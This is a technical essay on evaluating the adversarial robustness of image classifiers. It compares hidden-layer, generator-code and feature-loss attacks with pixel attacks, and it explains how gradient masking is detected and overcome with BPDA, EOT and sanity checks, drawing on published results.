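The latent test gives the wrong result for both classifiers, and no other radius fixes this. With r = 0.3, the ball covers the ellipse and the first classifier correctly fails, but the second still fails when it should pass. At this radius, the test would reject a classifier even if fooling it required changing the second pixel by nearly 3, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. With r = 0.003, the ball fits inside the ellipse, so every failure is real, but along the first axis the test only covers image changes of up to 0.0003, a hundredth of the budget.

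In a deep network the reachable set is curved, and its shape differs from image to image. It can also have far fewer dimensions than the latent space. A first layer with 64 channels at full resolution turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 activations. The reachable set then has at most 3,072 dimensions, so almost no point of the latent ball corresponds to an image. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every latent state. When they perturb a hidden layer, they clip the activations to the range seen in the current batch of images. This removes the most implausible values, but activations that are each in range can still form a combination that no image produces.

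If a defence resizes, compresses or denoises the image, that step is also part of the encoder. The attacker has to change the image before that step, even if gradients can't pass through it.

### Rescaling changes the latent result but not the classifier

Multiply the encoder's output by a positive number s, and let the head divide its input by s before doing anything else:

h′(g′(x)) = h(s · g(x) ÷ s) = h(g(x))

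Each image's class scores are unchanged, so every attack on the image gives the same result as before. But in latent space, each boundary is s times as far from the clean activations. With s = 10, the boundaries in the example lie 2 and 0.2 away, and both classifiers pass the latent test at r = 0.05. With s = 0.1, they lie 0.02 and 0.002 away, and both classifiers fail.

Ordinary networks allow this change without any extra parts. Many use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(s · a) = s · ReLU(a) for any positive s. A developer can multiply one layer's weights and biases by s and divide the next layer's weights by s. By choosing s, the developer could move latent accuracy at a fixed radius from almost zero up to clean accuracy without changing the classifier's robustness.

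Pixels don't have this problem because the image format sets their scale, so 8/255 means eight brightness levels for every network. Applying ε to normalised values, the error described earlier, is the same mistake, with normalisation as a very simple encoder.

Measuring each activation relative to its usual spread would work in the two-pixel example if both pixels varied equally, because it would undo the multiplication by 10 and 0.1. In a deep network, it removes the arbitrary scale but leaves the mismatch in shape. An activation may vary widely between a cat and a ship yet hardly move when the attacker changes each pixel by 8/255. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance because neurons can have very different ranges, and found no clear difference in their training results.

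### How the choice of radius affects a real test

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* takes the radius from actual image attacks. It generates an adversarial image x_adv for each test image and sets

r ∝ average of ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖∞

The paper then runs PGD on the hidden layers of networks trained on PGD examples. Accuracy is lower than under the image attack and generally falls with depth, though it recovers in the last few layers. The paper concludes that these hidden layers remain highly vulnerable.

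This is a much better choice than an arbitrary radius, but it doesn't make the ball match the reachable set. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 activations and that an adversarial image shifts one of them by 0.5 and the rest by 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, so the latent attacker may shift all 1,000 activations by 0.5. The resulting perturbation has a Euclidean length of 15.8, compared with 1.7 for the one caused by the image. Low latent accuracy is therefore compatible with the network's much higher accuracy under image attacks. The radius is also based on an average, so some images can move their activations further than the test allows.

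### Three attacks that share a name

Researchers use "latent attack" for three different procedures. A hidden-layer attack perturbs activations, as above. A generator-code attack uses a generator G, a second network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The attacker finds a code z for the original image and perturbs z. Researchers call the set of images that a generator can produce its manifold, so they also call this an on-manifold attack. In the third procedure, the attacker changes the pixels as usual but chooses the changes using a loss computed on hidden features.

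| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where the limit applies | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer attack | Activations, g(x) + λ | Hidden layer | The head errs at those activations, which may not correspond to any image |
| Generator-code attack | Code, giving the image G(z + λ) | Code | The classifier errs on that generated image, which may differ from the original by more than ε |
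| Pixel attack with a feature loss | Pixels, x + δ | Pixels | The classifier isn't robust on x |

The pixel attack with a feature loss is an image-space attack, because the loss only directs the search. Its successes therefore count fully towards robust accuracy.

### Pixel attacks that use hidden features

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu train a small classifier on the output of a hidden layer, then run PGD on the pixels to raise that classifier's loss, ignoring the full network's loss. They ran 100 steps of this attack on each of seven published defences, one residual block (a group of layers) at a time. Images that disrupted an early block's output often fooled the complete network too, and some defences that had resisted ordinary PGD failed badly.

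One likely reason is that the defences had trained the final output in ways that made its loss a poor guide for the attacker. The attacker's small classifier has its own loss, which the defender never flattened. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that a flat loss at the output doesn't imply equally stable hidden features.

The full LAFEAT attack also uses momentum, a different output loss, a changing step size and several target classes. Yu and colleagues claim that it was the strongest attack available at the time against a wide range of defences. That comparison doesn't show how much the hidden features contributed, since the other components strengthen attacks too. The experiment on seven defences is more informative on this point because it changes mainly the loss.

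The Latent Attack from *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* first finds a small perturbation of the hidden-layer activations that makes the head misclassify. It then adjusts the pixels, within the image budget, to bring the image's actual activations as close as possible to the perturbed ones, and repeats both stages. The table gives the accuracy under this attack and under PGD.

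| Dataset | Latent Attack (%) | PGD (%) | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78 | 92.52 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46 | 47.41 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87 | 23.01 | 10 |

The Latent Attack is clearly stronger only on MNIST. If the hidden layers were as fragile under image attacks as the hidden-layer test suggests, aiming at their weak points should have worked much better. A natural explanation is that changing the pixels usually can't produce the target activations. The attack worked best when it targeted the first or second layer tested, where few operations separate the activations from the pixels.

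An evaluator can therefore add a feature loss to the losses tried on the pixels. The feature loss is most useful against a defence that changes the output layer or its loss, as many of the defences LAFEAT attacks do.

### Training in one space and testing in the other

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether robustness in a generator's code implies robustness in pixels. If it did, a network trained on generator-code attacks would resist PGD. They trained the image generator StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad categories, then replaced every photograph, including 7,200 test images, with the closest image the generator could produce. Each image in the resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, therefore has an exact code.

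They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these images in five ways. The image budget was 4/255 and the code budget 0.02, both under ℓ∞. They tested the classifiers with three attacks on the pixels (FGSM, PGD-50 and a momentum version of PGD) and one on the codes, a 50-step PGD attack they call OM-PGD-50. "Worst of three" counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all three pixel attacks.

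| Training examples | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-50 (%) | Momentum attack (%) | Worst of three (%) | OM-PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.72 | 2.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attack, 5 steps | 73.31 | 48.02 | 38.88 | 39.21 | 38.80 | 7.23 |
| Code attack, 1 step | 80.77 | 17.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20.19 |
| Code attack, 5 steps | 78.10 | 21.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 27.53 |
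| Both attacks, 5 steps each | 77.96 | 49.12 | 37.86 | 37.65 | 36.66 | 20.53 |

The network trained on five-step code attacks has the highest accuracy under OM-PGD-50, but its accuracy under PGD-50 on the pixels is only 0.25%, or about 18 of the 7,200 images. An evaluator who ran only the code attack would rank the network trained on pixel attacks fourth of the five, although it has the highest accuracy under PGD-50. The result doesn't depend on whether PGD-50 was strong enough, because a stronger pixel attack could only lower the 0.25%.

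Training on pixel attacks gave weak protection against the code attack, raising accuracy from 0.26% to 7.23%. The table's 38.88% and 27.53% shouldn't be compared, since there is no reason to treat a code budget of 0.02 as equivalent to a pixel budget of 4/255.

Lin and colleagues also tested the networks on the original photographs, which the generator can't reproduce exactly. Under PGD-50, accuracy was 37.32% for the network trained on pixel attacks, 0.35% for the one trained on five-step code attacks and 34.63% for the one trained on both. The near-total failure of the network trained only on code attacks therefore isn't specific to the generated images.

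Compared with training on pixel attacks alone, training on both attacks lowers accuracy under pixel attacks by a point or two but raises it under other attacks. On OM-ImageNet, accuracy rose from 19.76% to 31.78% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and from 41.98% to 51.36% under an ℓ2 attack.

The gain in clean accuracy from training on code attacks fits the findings of *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, 2019). According to Lin and colleagues, on-manifold training in that study improved accuracy on new images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces. Lin's group built OM-ImageNet partly because those datasets contain little texture. An attack on the generator's code produces something like an unusual but plausible new example, so training on it is closer to adding data than to defending against a pixel attacker.

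### Searching both spaces at once

A generator such as StyleGAN changes most photographs when it reconstructs them. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, avoid this by using a flow model, a generator with an exact inverse. Every image x has the code G⁻¹(x), and turning that code back into an image returns x. Their joint attack perturbs the code by λ and the resulting image by δ:

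maximise L(f(G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ), y)

They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of attack, using an image budget of 8/255 unless the table lists another. Their own method, in the sixth row, also blends pairs of images before attacking them. The DMAT row shows the results for Lin and colleagues' method, which trains on separate pixel and code attacks.

| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Joint attack, 50 steps (%) |
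|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 84.15 | 49.85 | 44.71 | 45.71 |
| Pixel attack, budget 16/255 | 68.91 | 52.78 | 47.32 | 47.95 |
| DMAT | 82.77 | 45.01 | 34.08 | 36.78 |
| Joint attack, inexact generator | 76.43 | 47.04 | 43.10 | 43.82 |
| Joint attack, flow model | 82.75 | 53.15 | 47.47 | 47.10 |
| Joint attack, flow model, blended images | 83.16 | 53.68 | 47.58 | 47.43 |
| TRADES | 82.86 | 53.88 | 48.87 | 48.27 |

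Adding perturbations of a flow model's code to the pixel attack used in training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.71% to 47.47%. A larger pixel budget achieved about the same robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 1.4 points for the joint attack, so the code perturbations seem to do more than make the attack larger. TRADES, which uses no generator, still did slightly better. Lau and colleagues also state that perturbing the code alone gives no robustness to ℓp attacks, even though the flow model reproduces every image exactly.

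The code budget is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.02 in the setup description and as 0.002 in the discussion of the experiment. A tenfold discrepancy is harder to spot in a code budget than in a pixel budget, which has a more familiar scale. Raising a pixel budget from 8/255 to 80/255, for example, would visibly spoil the image.

The joint attack doesn't replace a good pixel attack as a test, either. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary pixel attack, so the joint set contains every pixel perturbation within the budget, and true accuracy under the joint attack can't be higher than true robust accuracy. Yet in four of the seven rows the joint attack left more images correctly classified than AutoAttack did, so it missed some pixel perturbations that cause errors.

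### Whether the two kinds of robustness rise together

A latent test could still be useful for ranking classifiers if those that resist code attacks also tended to resist pixel attacks. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, compared resistance to the two attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), face photographs labelled by gender (CelebA) and pictures of bedrooms and churches (LSUN). For each dataset they trained five small classifiers and used PGD to estimate the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, which is larger for more robust classifiers.

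| Training | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, code | CelebA, pixels | CelebA, code | LSUN, pixels | LSUN, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 0.0919 | 0.3061 | 0.0037 | 0.0801 | 0.0025 | 0.0794 |
| Several epochs | 0.0892 | 0.3300 | 0.0041 | 0.0972 | 0.0031 | 0.1062 |
| Ordinary data augmentation | 0.1124 | 0.3373 | 0.0033 | 0.0914 | 0.0051 | 0.1037 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1702 | 0.3316 | 0.0143 | 0.0957 | 0.0167 | 0.0976 |
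| Augmentation and noise | 0.1687 | 0.3385 | 0.0135 | 0.0828 | 0.0192 | 0.1017 |

All distances are Euclidean, scaled for the number of dimensions. The code search started from each test image's code, moved about a tenth of the way towards the centre of the code space, where images are more typical.

On CelebA, the smallest pixel perturbation was about three and a half times as large after training with noise as after several epochs of ordinary training, but the smallest code perturbation was slightly smaller. On LSUN, the pixel perturbation was more than five times as large, and the code perturbation was again smaller. Buzhinsky and colleagues found either no association or a negative one between pixel and code robustness on these two datasets. Robustness to code attacks was instead associated with higher clean accuracy, consistent with the results of Stutz and colleagues. On MNIST, pixel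 and code robustness were positively correlated, but the code perturbations were so large that they reached codes on which the generator had never trained.

With only five classifiers per dataset, the size of any correlation is very uncertain. The networks were small, and the robust ones were trained on noise instead of PGD examples. Still, the study is good evidence that a large gain in pixel robustness can leave robustness to code attacks unchanged.

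It also shows that an attack on the code can reveal pixel robustness if the change is measured in the generated image. The smallest code perturbations were no larger for the robust classifiers, but the images they produced differed more from the originals in pixel terms.

A generator also adds its own errors to the test. On CelebA, about half of the smallest code perturbations in the setting shown here produced images with visible flaws. When a classifier mislabels a distorted face, a person has to decide whether the classifier or the generator caused the error.

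### Latent perturbations as a training method

In latent adversarial training, a developer perturbs a network's hidden activations while training it to keep giving the right answer. The network may learn something from this that also helps against image attacks, but the evaluator still has to test the finished network on perturbed images.

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* takes networks already trained on PGD examples and trains them for one to five more epochs on a weighted sum of two losses, one for adversarial images and one for adversarial activations. It compares this with further training on adversarial images alone and with using random noise in place of adversarial activations. The first three result columns give accuracy under 100 steps of PGD on the pixels.

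| Dataset | Images only, PGD (%) | Images and random latent noise, PGD (%) | Images and latent attack, PGD (%) | Images only, clean (%) | Images and latent attack, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 | 87.27 | 87.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 | 60.38 | 60.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 | 91.88 | 91.65 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 | 91.83 | 89.86 |
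| MNIST | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 | 98.40 | 98.38 |

The gain is about four to seven points on every dataset except MNIST, and random noise doesn't reproduce it. On CIFAR-10 the network also did better under several black-box attacks, which makes it less likely that the extra training only made the gradients less useful to the attack. But the table reports the best-performing layer for each dataset, which slightly overstates the gain, and the comparison predates AutoAttack.

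Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, use latent perturbations to prevent the catastrophic overfitting described earlier. Their method, SLAT, perturbs the input and two early hidden layers in a single step. At each of these layers the perturbation is

δₖ = ηₖ · sign(∇ₖL)

where ∇ₖL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer k and ηₖ is the step size. One backward pass supplies all the gradients, so training takes about as long as with FGSM. In the linear approximation, the perturbation at layer k raises the loss by ηₖ times the sum of the absolute values of that gradient. Training against it therefore favours small gradients. Park and Lee argue that this makes the loss closer to linear, in which case a single step approximates the worst perturbation better.

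They tested the networks on images, using PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255. These are their CIFAR-10 results for five methods, all with the same architecture:

| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD-50-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86 | 51.63 | 48.65 | 383.2 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88 | 48.90 | 46.22 | 297.9 |
| FGSM, zero start | 87.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100.5 |
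| FGSM, random start | 90.76 | 3.90 | 0.44 | 99.7 |
| SLAT | 85.91 | 47.06 | 44.62 | 104.6 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed gradient alignment, which penalizes gradients that change direction close to an image. SLAT is less robust than gradient alignment and PGD training but takes about a third of the time. On CIFAR-100, SLAT reached 23.02% under AutoAttack and PGD training reached 26.00%. Most of the robustness measured by PGD-50-10 remains under AutoAttack, so SLAT's gain over plain FGSM is real.

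SLAT isn't evidence that latent perturbations can do the job alone, because it always perturbs the input as well. The choice of hidden layers also matters a great deal, as Park and Lee found when they moved the latent perturbations deeper into the network:

| Layers perturbed, besides the input | Clean (%) | PGD-50-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second groups | 85.91 | 47.06 | 44.62 |
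| Third and fourth groups | 84.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All four groups | 81.41 | 47.30 | 43.58 |

The network in the middle row was trained on perturbations of both its input and its deeper layers, yet an image attack fooled it every time. This failure doesn't show in its clean accuracy, only in a test that attacks the image.

The step size was 8/255 at every layer. At the input this means eight brightness levels, but at a hidden layer it is only a small number that worked well. That is enough for training, because the developer can judge the choice by the final accuracy under image attacks, but a test has no such check to correct a bad choice.

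Casper and colleagues train for a different purpose, which is to make a model withstand failures that its developers didn't anticipate. They state that their threat model isn't an attacker with access to the hidden layers. They first planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a wrong label, in an ImageNet classifier. They then trained the classifier on clean data for one epoch with perturbations of either the pixels or a late hidden layer, or with random latent noise.

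The test used 18 image attacks that were not used in training. Latent training gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and accuracy under these attacks. Its improvement in the area under the trade-off curve was 68% greater than that from training on pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks made some networks more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

Casper and colleagues removed FGSM and PGD from their original set of 20 attacks because these two resemble the attacks used in training. That was the right decision for a study of unfamiliar attacks, but the result therefore doesn't establish how robust the network is within an ℓ∞ budget. A developer who wants to claim 40% robust accuracy at 4/255 because of latent training still has to run PGD on the pixels.

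### When a latent test is worth running

A latent test is easiest to defend as a conservative test. If the latent ball covers the reachable set for every test image, true accuracy over the ball can't exceed true robust accuracy on images. To guarantee coverage, the evaluator needs a Lipschitz constant K for the encoder, meaning that no change to the image moves the activations more than K times as far. A ball of radius r = Kε is then large enough. In the two-pixel example, K is 10 and r is 0.3.

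Finding a useful K for a deep encoder is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but it may be far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, though the full encoder may never stretch a distance by nearly that much. Measuring the stretch on random or adversarial images can give a value that is too small, because an untested image may move the activations further.

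Coverage isn't enough by itself, either. A latent attack can miss errors just as an image attack can, so measured latent accuracy is an upper bound on true latent accuracy. It may end up above true robust accuracy even when the ball covers everything. Only a proof that the head makes no error in the ball carries over to images. If the head is a single linear layer and the latent ball uses the ℓ2 norm, the proof is short. Let mⱼ be the true class's score minus that of wrong class j, and let w_y and wⱼ be the weights of the two classes. The head is correct throughout the ball if, for every wrong class,

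mⱼ > r · ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂

With a gap of 3 between the scores and a weight difference of length 2, the head is safe up to r = 1.5. This certifies the image up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 if K = 10, but only about 0.0015 if K = 1,024.

Attacks on the hidden layers can also reveal weaknesses that no known image attack finds. Casper and colleagues argue that the space of possible inputs is too large to search, and that some failures may be easier to trigger from the hidden layers than from the input. Once a hidden-layer attack has caused an error, the evaluator can look for an image that causes it too, by adjusting the pixels until the activations approach those that the attack produced. If the full classifier misclassifies an image within the budget, that image is an ordinary adversarial example and lowers robust accuracy. If the search finds no such image, the weakness may be unreachable within the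 budget, or the search may have been too weak.

For some threat models, a latent attack is the right one. For example, a phone may compute the activations and send them to a server that runs the head, so someone who can alter the message can perturb the activations directly. Generator-code attacks suit questions such as whether changes in pose or lighting fool a classifier, since pixel budgets don't describe these changes well. The evaluator then has to state the limit in those terms and have people check that the generated images still match their labels.

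The wording of a claim should follow from what the attack changed:

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden-layer attack finds an error | The head errs within r of the clean activations | An adversarial image exists within ε |
| A hidden-layer attack finds no error | This attack failed at this layer and radius | The classifier is robust on images |
| A proof rules out errors in a ball that covers the reachable set | The classifier is robust on this image within ε | The classifier is robust at a larger ε |
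| A code attack finds an error | The classifier errs on this generated image | The error lies within ε, unless the evaluator has measured the pixels |
| A pixel attack with a feature loss finds an error within ε | The classifier isn't robust on this image | The hidden layer used in the loss caused the error |

A paper that reports a latent test should name the layer or generator, give the norm and radius, and explain how the authors chose the radius. For a hidden layer, it should also give the typical size of the activations, because readers otherwise can't tell whether r = 0.05 is large or small. It should give the attack a different name from plain PGD-50, as Lin and colleagues do with OM-PGD-50, and report the accuracy under pixel attacks in the next column.

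## How to tell that the attack has failed

PGD can miss most of a model's adversarial examples even when it perturbs the right pixels and uses plenty of steps and restarts, because it takes the direction of every step from the gradient. Gradient masking means that following the gradients often fails to lead to adversarial examples, so a vulnerable model looks robust. Another kind of search may find these examples easily. The reported accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be more than 50 percentage points too high.

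Gradient masking can arise during training, as in catastrophic overfitting or logit squeezing, or be built into a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine relied on masking. Used alone, six of these fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under new attacks that kept to the original papers' limits, and the seventh fell to 55%. The two defences that held up both trained on adversarial examples.

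### How masking arises and what to do about it

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated scores | The gradient is exactly zero on confident images | A margin loss, or gradients taken before the softmax |
| A step with no useful derivative | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | A substitute gradient for that step |
| Randomness in the model | The same image gives a different gradient each time | Gradients averaged over many random draws |
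| A long chain of repeated computation | The gradient is tiny, enormous or not a number | A substitute gradient or a change of variable |

Saturated scores are the numerical problem described earlier, and changing the loss usually solves it. The other causes take more work.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Changing a value from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both round to 96, so the gradient is zero. But with a budget of eight levels, the attacker can raise the value to 108, which rounds to 112. The classifier's input then changes by 16, twice the budget, even though a zero gradient implies that the attacker's changes have no effect.

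Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) solves this by running the real defence forwards and replacing the troublesome step only when computing the gradient. If the preprocessing g leaves the image roughly as it was, the simplest substitute is to treat it as doing nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x)

BPDA has to keep the defence's real operation in the forward pass and replace it only in the backward pass. Replacing it in both passes was far less effective against one of the ICLR defences and useless against another. Each substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

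Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The original evaluation already gave reason to doubt the 80%, because adversarial examples made on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should have done at least as well.

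For a randomised model, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over K fresh random draws at every step:

g = (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y), summed over K draws tᵢ

Here tᵢ is one draw of the model's random transformation. Suppose that raising a certain colour value increases the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40%. A single draw then gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging five draws reduces this to 32%, 25 draws to 15% and 101 draws to about 2%. Averaging K draws takes K times as many gradient computations.

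Another of the ICLR defences enlarged each ImageNet picture by a random amount and padded it at a random position. Its developers attacked it using a small fixed set of these patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy on images the model had originally classified correctly. They ruled out a broader attack as "computationally impossible". There are only about 12,500 patterns by a simple count, and EOT doesn't have to try them all. It draws new patterns at each step, which keeps the attack from fitting itself to just a few. EOT lowered accuracy to 0.0%, even though an image counted as broken only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

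Purification defences run a generator to clean the image before classifying it, which can require many network evaluations in a row. If each evaluation halves the gradient, a gradient of 1 rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic after 150 evaluations. PixelDefend works this way, and its developers considered an attack on the whole system impractical. BPDA skips the long chain in the backward pass, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

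The other way to get round a purifier is a change of variable. The attacker searches only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged, so the purifier's gradient is no longer needed. Such adversarial examples exist for Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image its generator can produce. In practice, Defense-GAN's search for the nearest image is imprecise, so it alters these examples anyway. A BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving the defence with 55% accuracy. With a perfect search, its accuracy would have been 0%, so the 55% is probably due more to imprecision than to robustness.

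### When repeated attacks lower accuracy by chance

Randomness can also make a model look worse than it is. Testing the label after every step stops PGD from discarding a success, but it also gives a randomised model more opportunities to misclassify the image by chance. PGD-50-10 can test the label 500 times. If a model misclassifies an unmodified image with probability 0.001 each time, it has about a 39% chance of failing at least one of those tests even if the attack does nothing. A single wrong answer from a randomised model therefore doesn't prove that the perturbation caused it.

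In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) propose a network that computes a mean and a spread for its hidden features, draws 100 random feature vectors and returns the most frequent class. It can also reject an image when the votes are too divided. They point out that even a clean image is likely to be rejected at least once if someone evaluates it often enough.

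Their solution is to draw the noise vectors once and reuse them throughout a series of attacks. A clean image then gets the same answer every time, so if the model classifies it correctly, any error under attack must come from the perturbation. With chance errors removed this way and rejection turned off, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.61% under 100 steps of PGD. Adding ten restarts lowered it only to 54.57%, and running 1,000 steps instead lowered it only to 54.55%.

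If the noise is fixed, the attack may find a perturbation that works only with those noise vectors. The evaluator should test each finished perturbation on fresh draws and compare the model's error rates on the clean and perturbed images. If the model gets the clean image wrong in 1 draw out of 100 and the perturbed one wrong in 60, the perturbation is causing the extra errors. As a control, the evaluator can also run the model on the clean images as many times as the attack ran it, since any accuracy lost there is due to chance.

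Fixing the noise to a single random draw also helps with debugging, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack itself probably needs repair. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually bring the randomness back and watch the success rate fall.

### Checks that a sound attack should pass

Carlini and colleagues also list comparisons whose outcome is known in advance if the attack works:

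| Check | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε without limit | Accuracy falls to zero | The search gets stuck, or the code applies it wrongly |
| Raise ε in small increments | Accuracy never rises | The attack is badly tuned for the larger budgets |
| Add steps | Accuracy never rises | The code discards successes, or the steps are too large |
| Compare PGD with FGSM | PGD leaves lower accuracy | The search is trapped near its starting point |
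| Compare PGD with black-box and transferred attacks | PGD leaves lower accuracy | The gradients are misleading |
| Sample random perturbations | They break no image that PGD missed | The gradients are misleading, or PGD is badly tuned |

The clearest check is to run the attack with an unlimited budget. The attacker can then turn every image the same grey, so adversarial examples certainly exist, and an attack that doesn't find them has failed. The failure usually shows at much smaller budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 is enough to make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so if a model still scores 60% at that budget, the attack has almost certainly failed because of some quirk in the model's gradients.

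If the code records every success, an image broken at step 10 still counts as broken at step 100. Accuracy on a deterministic model therefore can't rise with more steps, so a rise points to a mistake in the code. Plotting the loss for a single image can help find the cause. The loss should move in the attacker's favour at most steps, and if it jumps about, a smaller step size may help.

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack leaves a model with lower accuracy than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples. Some black-box attacks estimate gradients by querying the model's scores at nearby points. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, moving along the edge of the misclassified region. These attacks can take more than 100,000 queries per image. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing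 results image by image, because there should be very few images on which PGD fails and a gradient-free attack succeeds. The RobustBench leaderboard runs a version of this check automatically. It flags a model when Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, leaves lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks.

On a randomised model, passing this check means much less, because gradient-free attacks work poorly against noise. Under six white-box attacks, the randomised network of Addepalli and colleagues had 51.00% accuracy and a comparable deterministic one had 49.80%. Under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, the figures were 70.40% and 55.52%. The gap grew from about 1 point to about 15, most likely because the randomness disrupted Square Attack.

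In a transferred attack, the evaluator makes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the defended one. How demanding the test is depends on the source network. Carlini and colleagues suggest using both a model as similar as possible to the target, such as the same network without the defence, and an adversarially trained one. Addepalli and colleagues used a normally trained network of the same architecture, and the defended network's accuracy was about 76%, close to its 77.68% on clean images. This result passes the check, but an adversarially trained source would have made the test harder.

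Random sampling is simple but slow. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images, which comes to tens of millions of evaluations. A random perturbation shifts the scores far less than one of the same size aligned with the gradient, so failing to find an adversarial example this way is weak evidence of robustness. If random sampling does find one that PGD missed, that is a serious warning that the PGD attack has failed.

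These checks are better at detecting a weak attack than at confirming that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every check on their list.

### Signs inside the attack

Comparing attacks means running several of them. Pintor and colleagues look for trouble mainly in the gradient-based attack itself, using six indicators:

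| Indicator | Triggers when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | The last point is classified correctly but an earlier one wasn't | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
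| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a limit on ε | A different loss |

They applied these indicators to seven published defences, with 100 test images each, and repaired the attack wherever an indicator triggered. The table gives robust accuracy before and after the repairs.

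| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated probabilities | 95 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic gradients, discarded successes | 67 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, discarded successes | 32 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | Only ten steps | 48 | 0 |
| Adversarial-input detector | Unnormalised gradients, too few steps | 77 | 1 |
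| JPEG compression | Attack aimed at the undefended network | 74 | 1 |
| Network with a rejection class | Unnormalised gradients, search trapped in the rejection class | 75 | 3 |

The k-Winners-Take-All network is deterministic, but its loss surface is so rough that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 small random perturbations of the image, which smooths the surface as EOT does for a random model. Two indicators still triggered on some images, so the measured robust accuracy of 9% may still be too high.

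No indicator triggered on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. This is encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defences because other researchers had already shown their evaluations to be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators catch known mistakes, but is weaker evidence that they would catch mistakes nobody has described yet.

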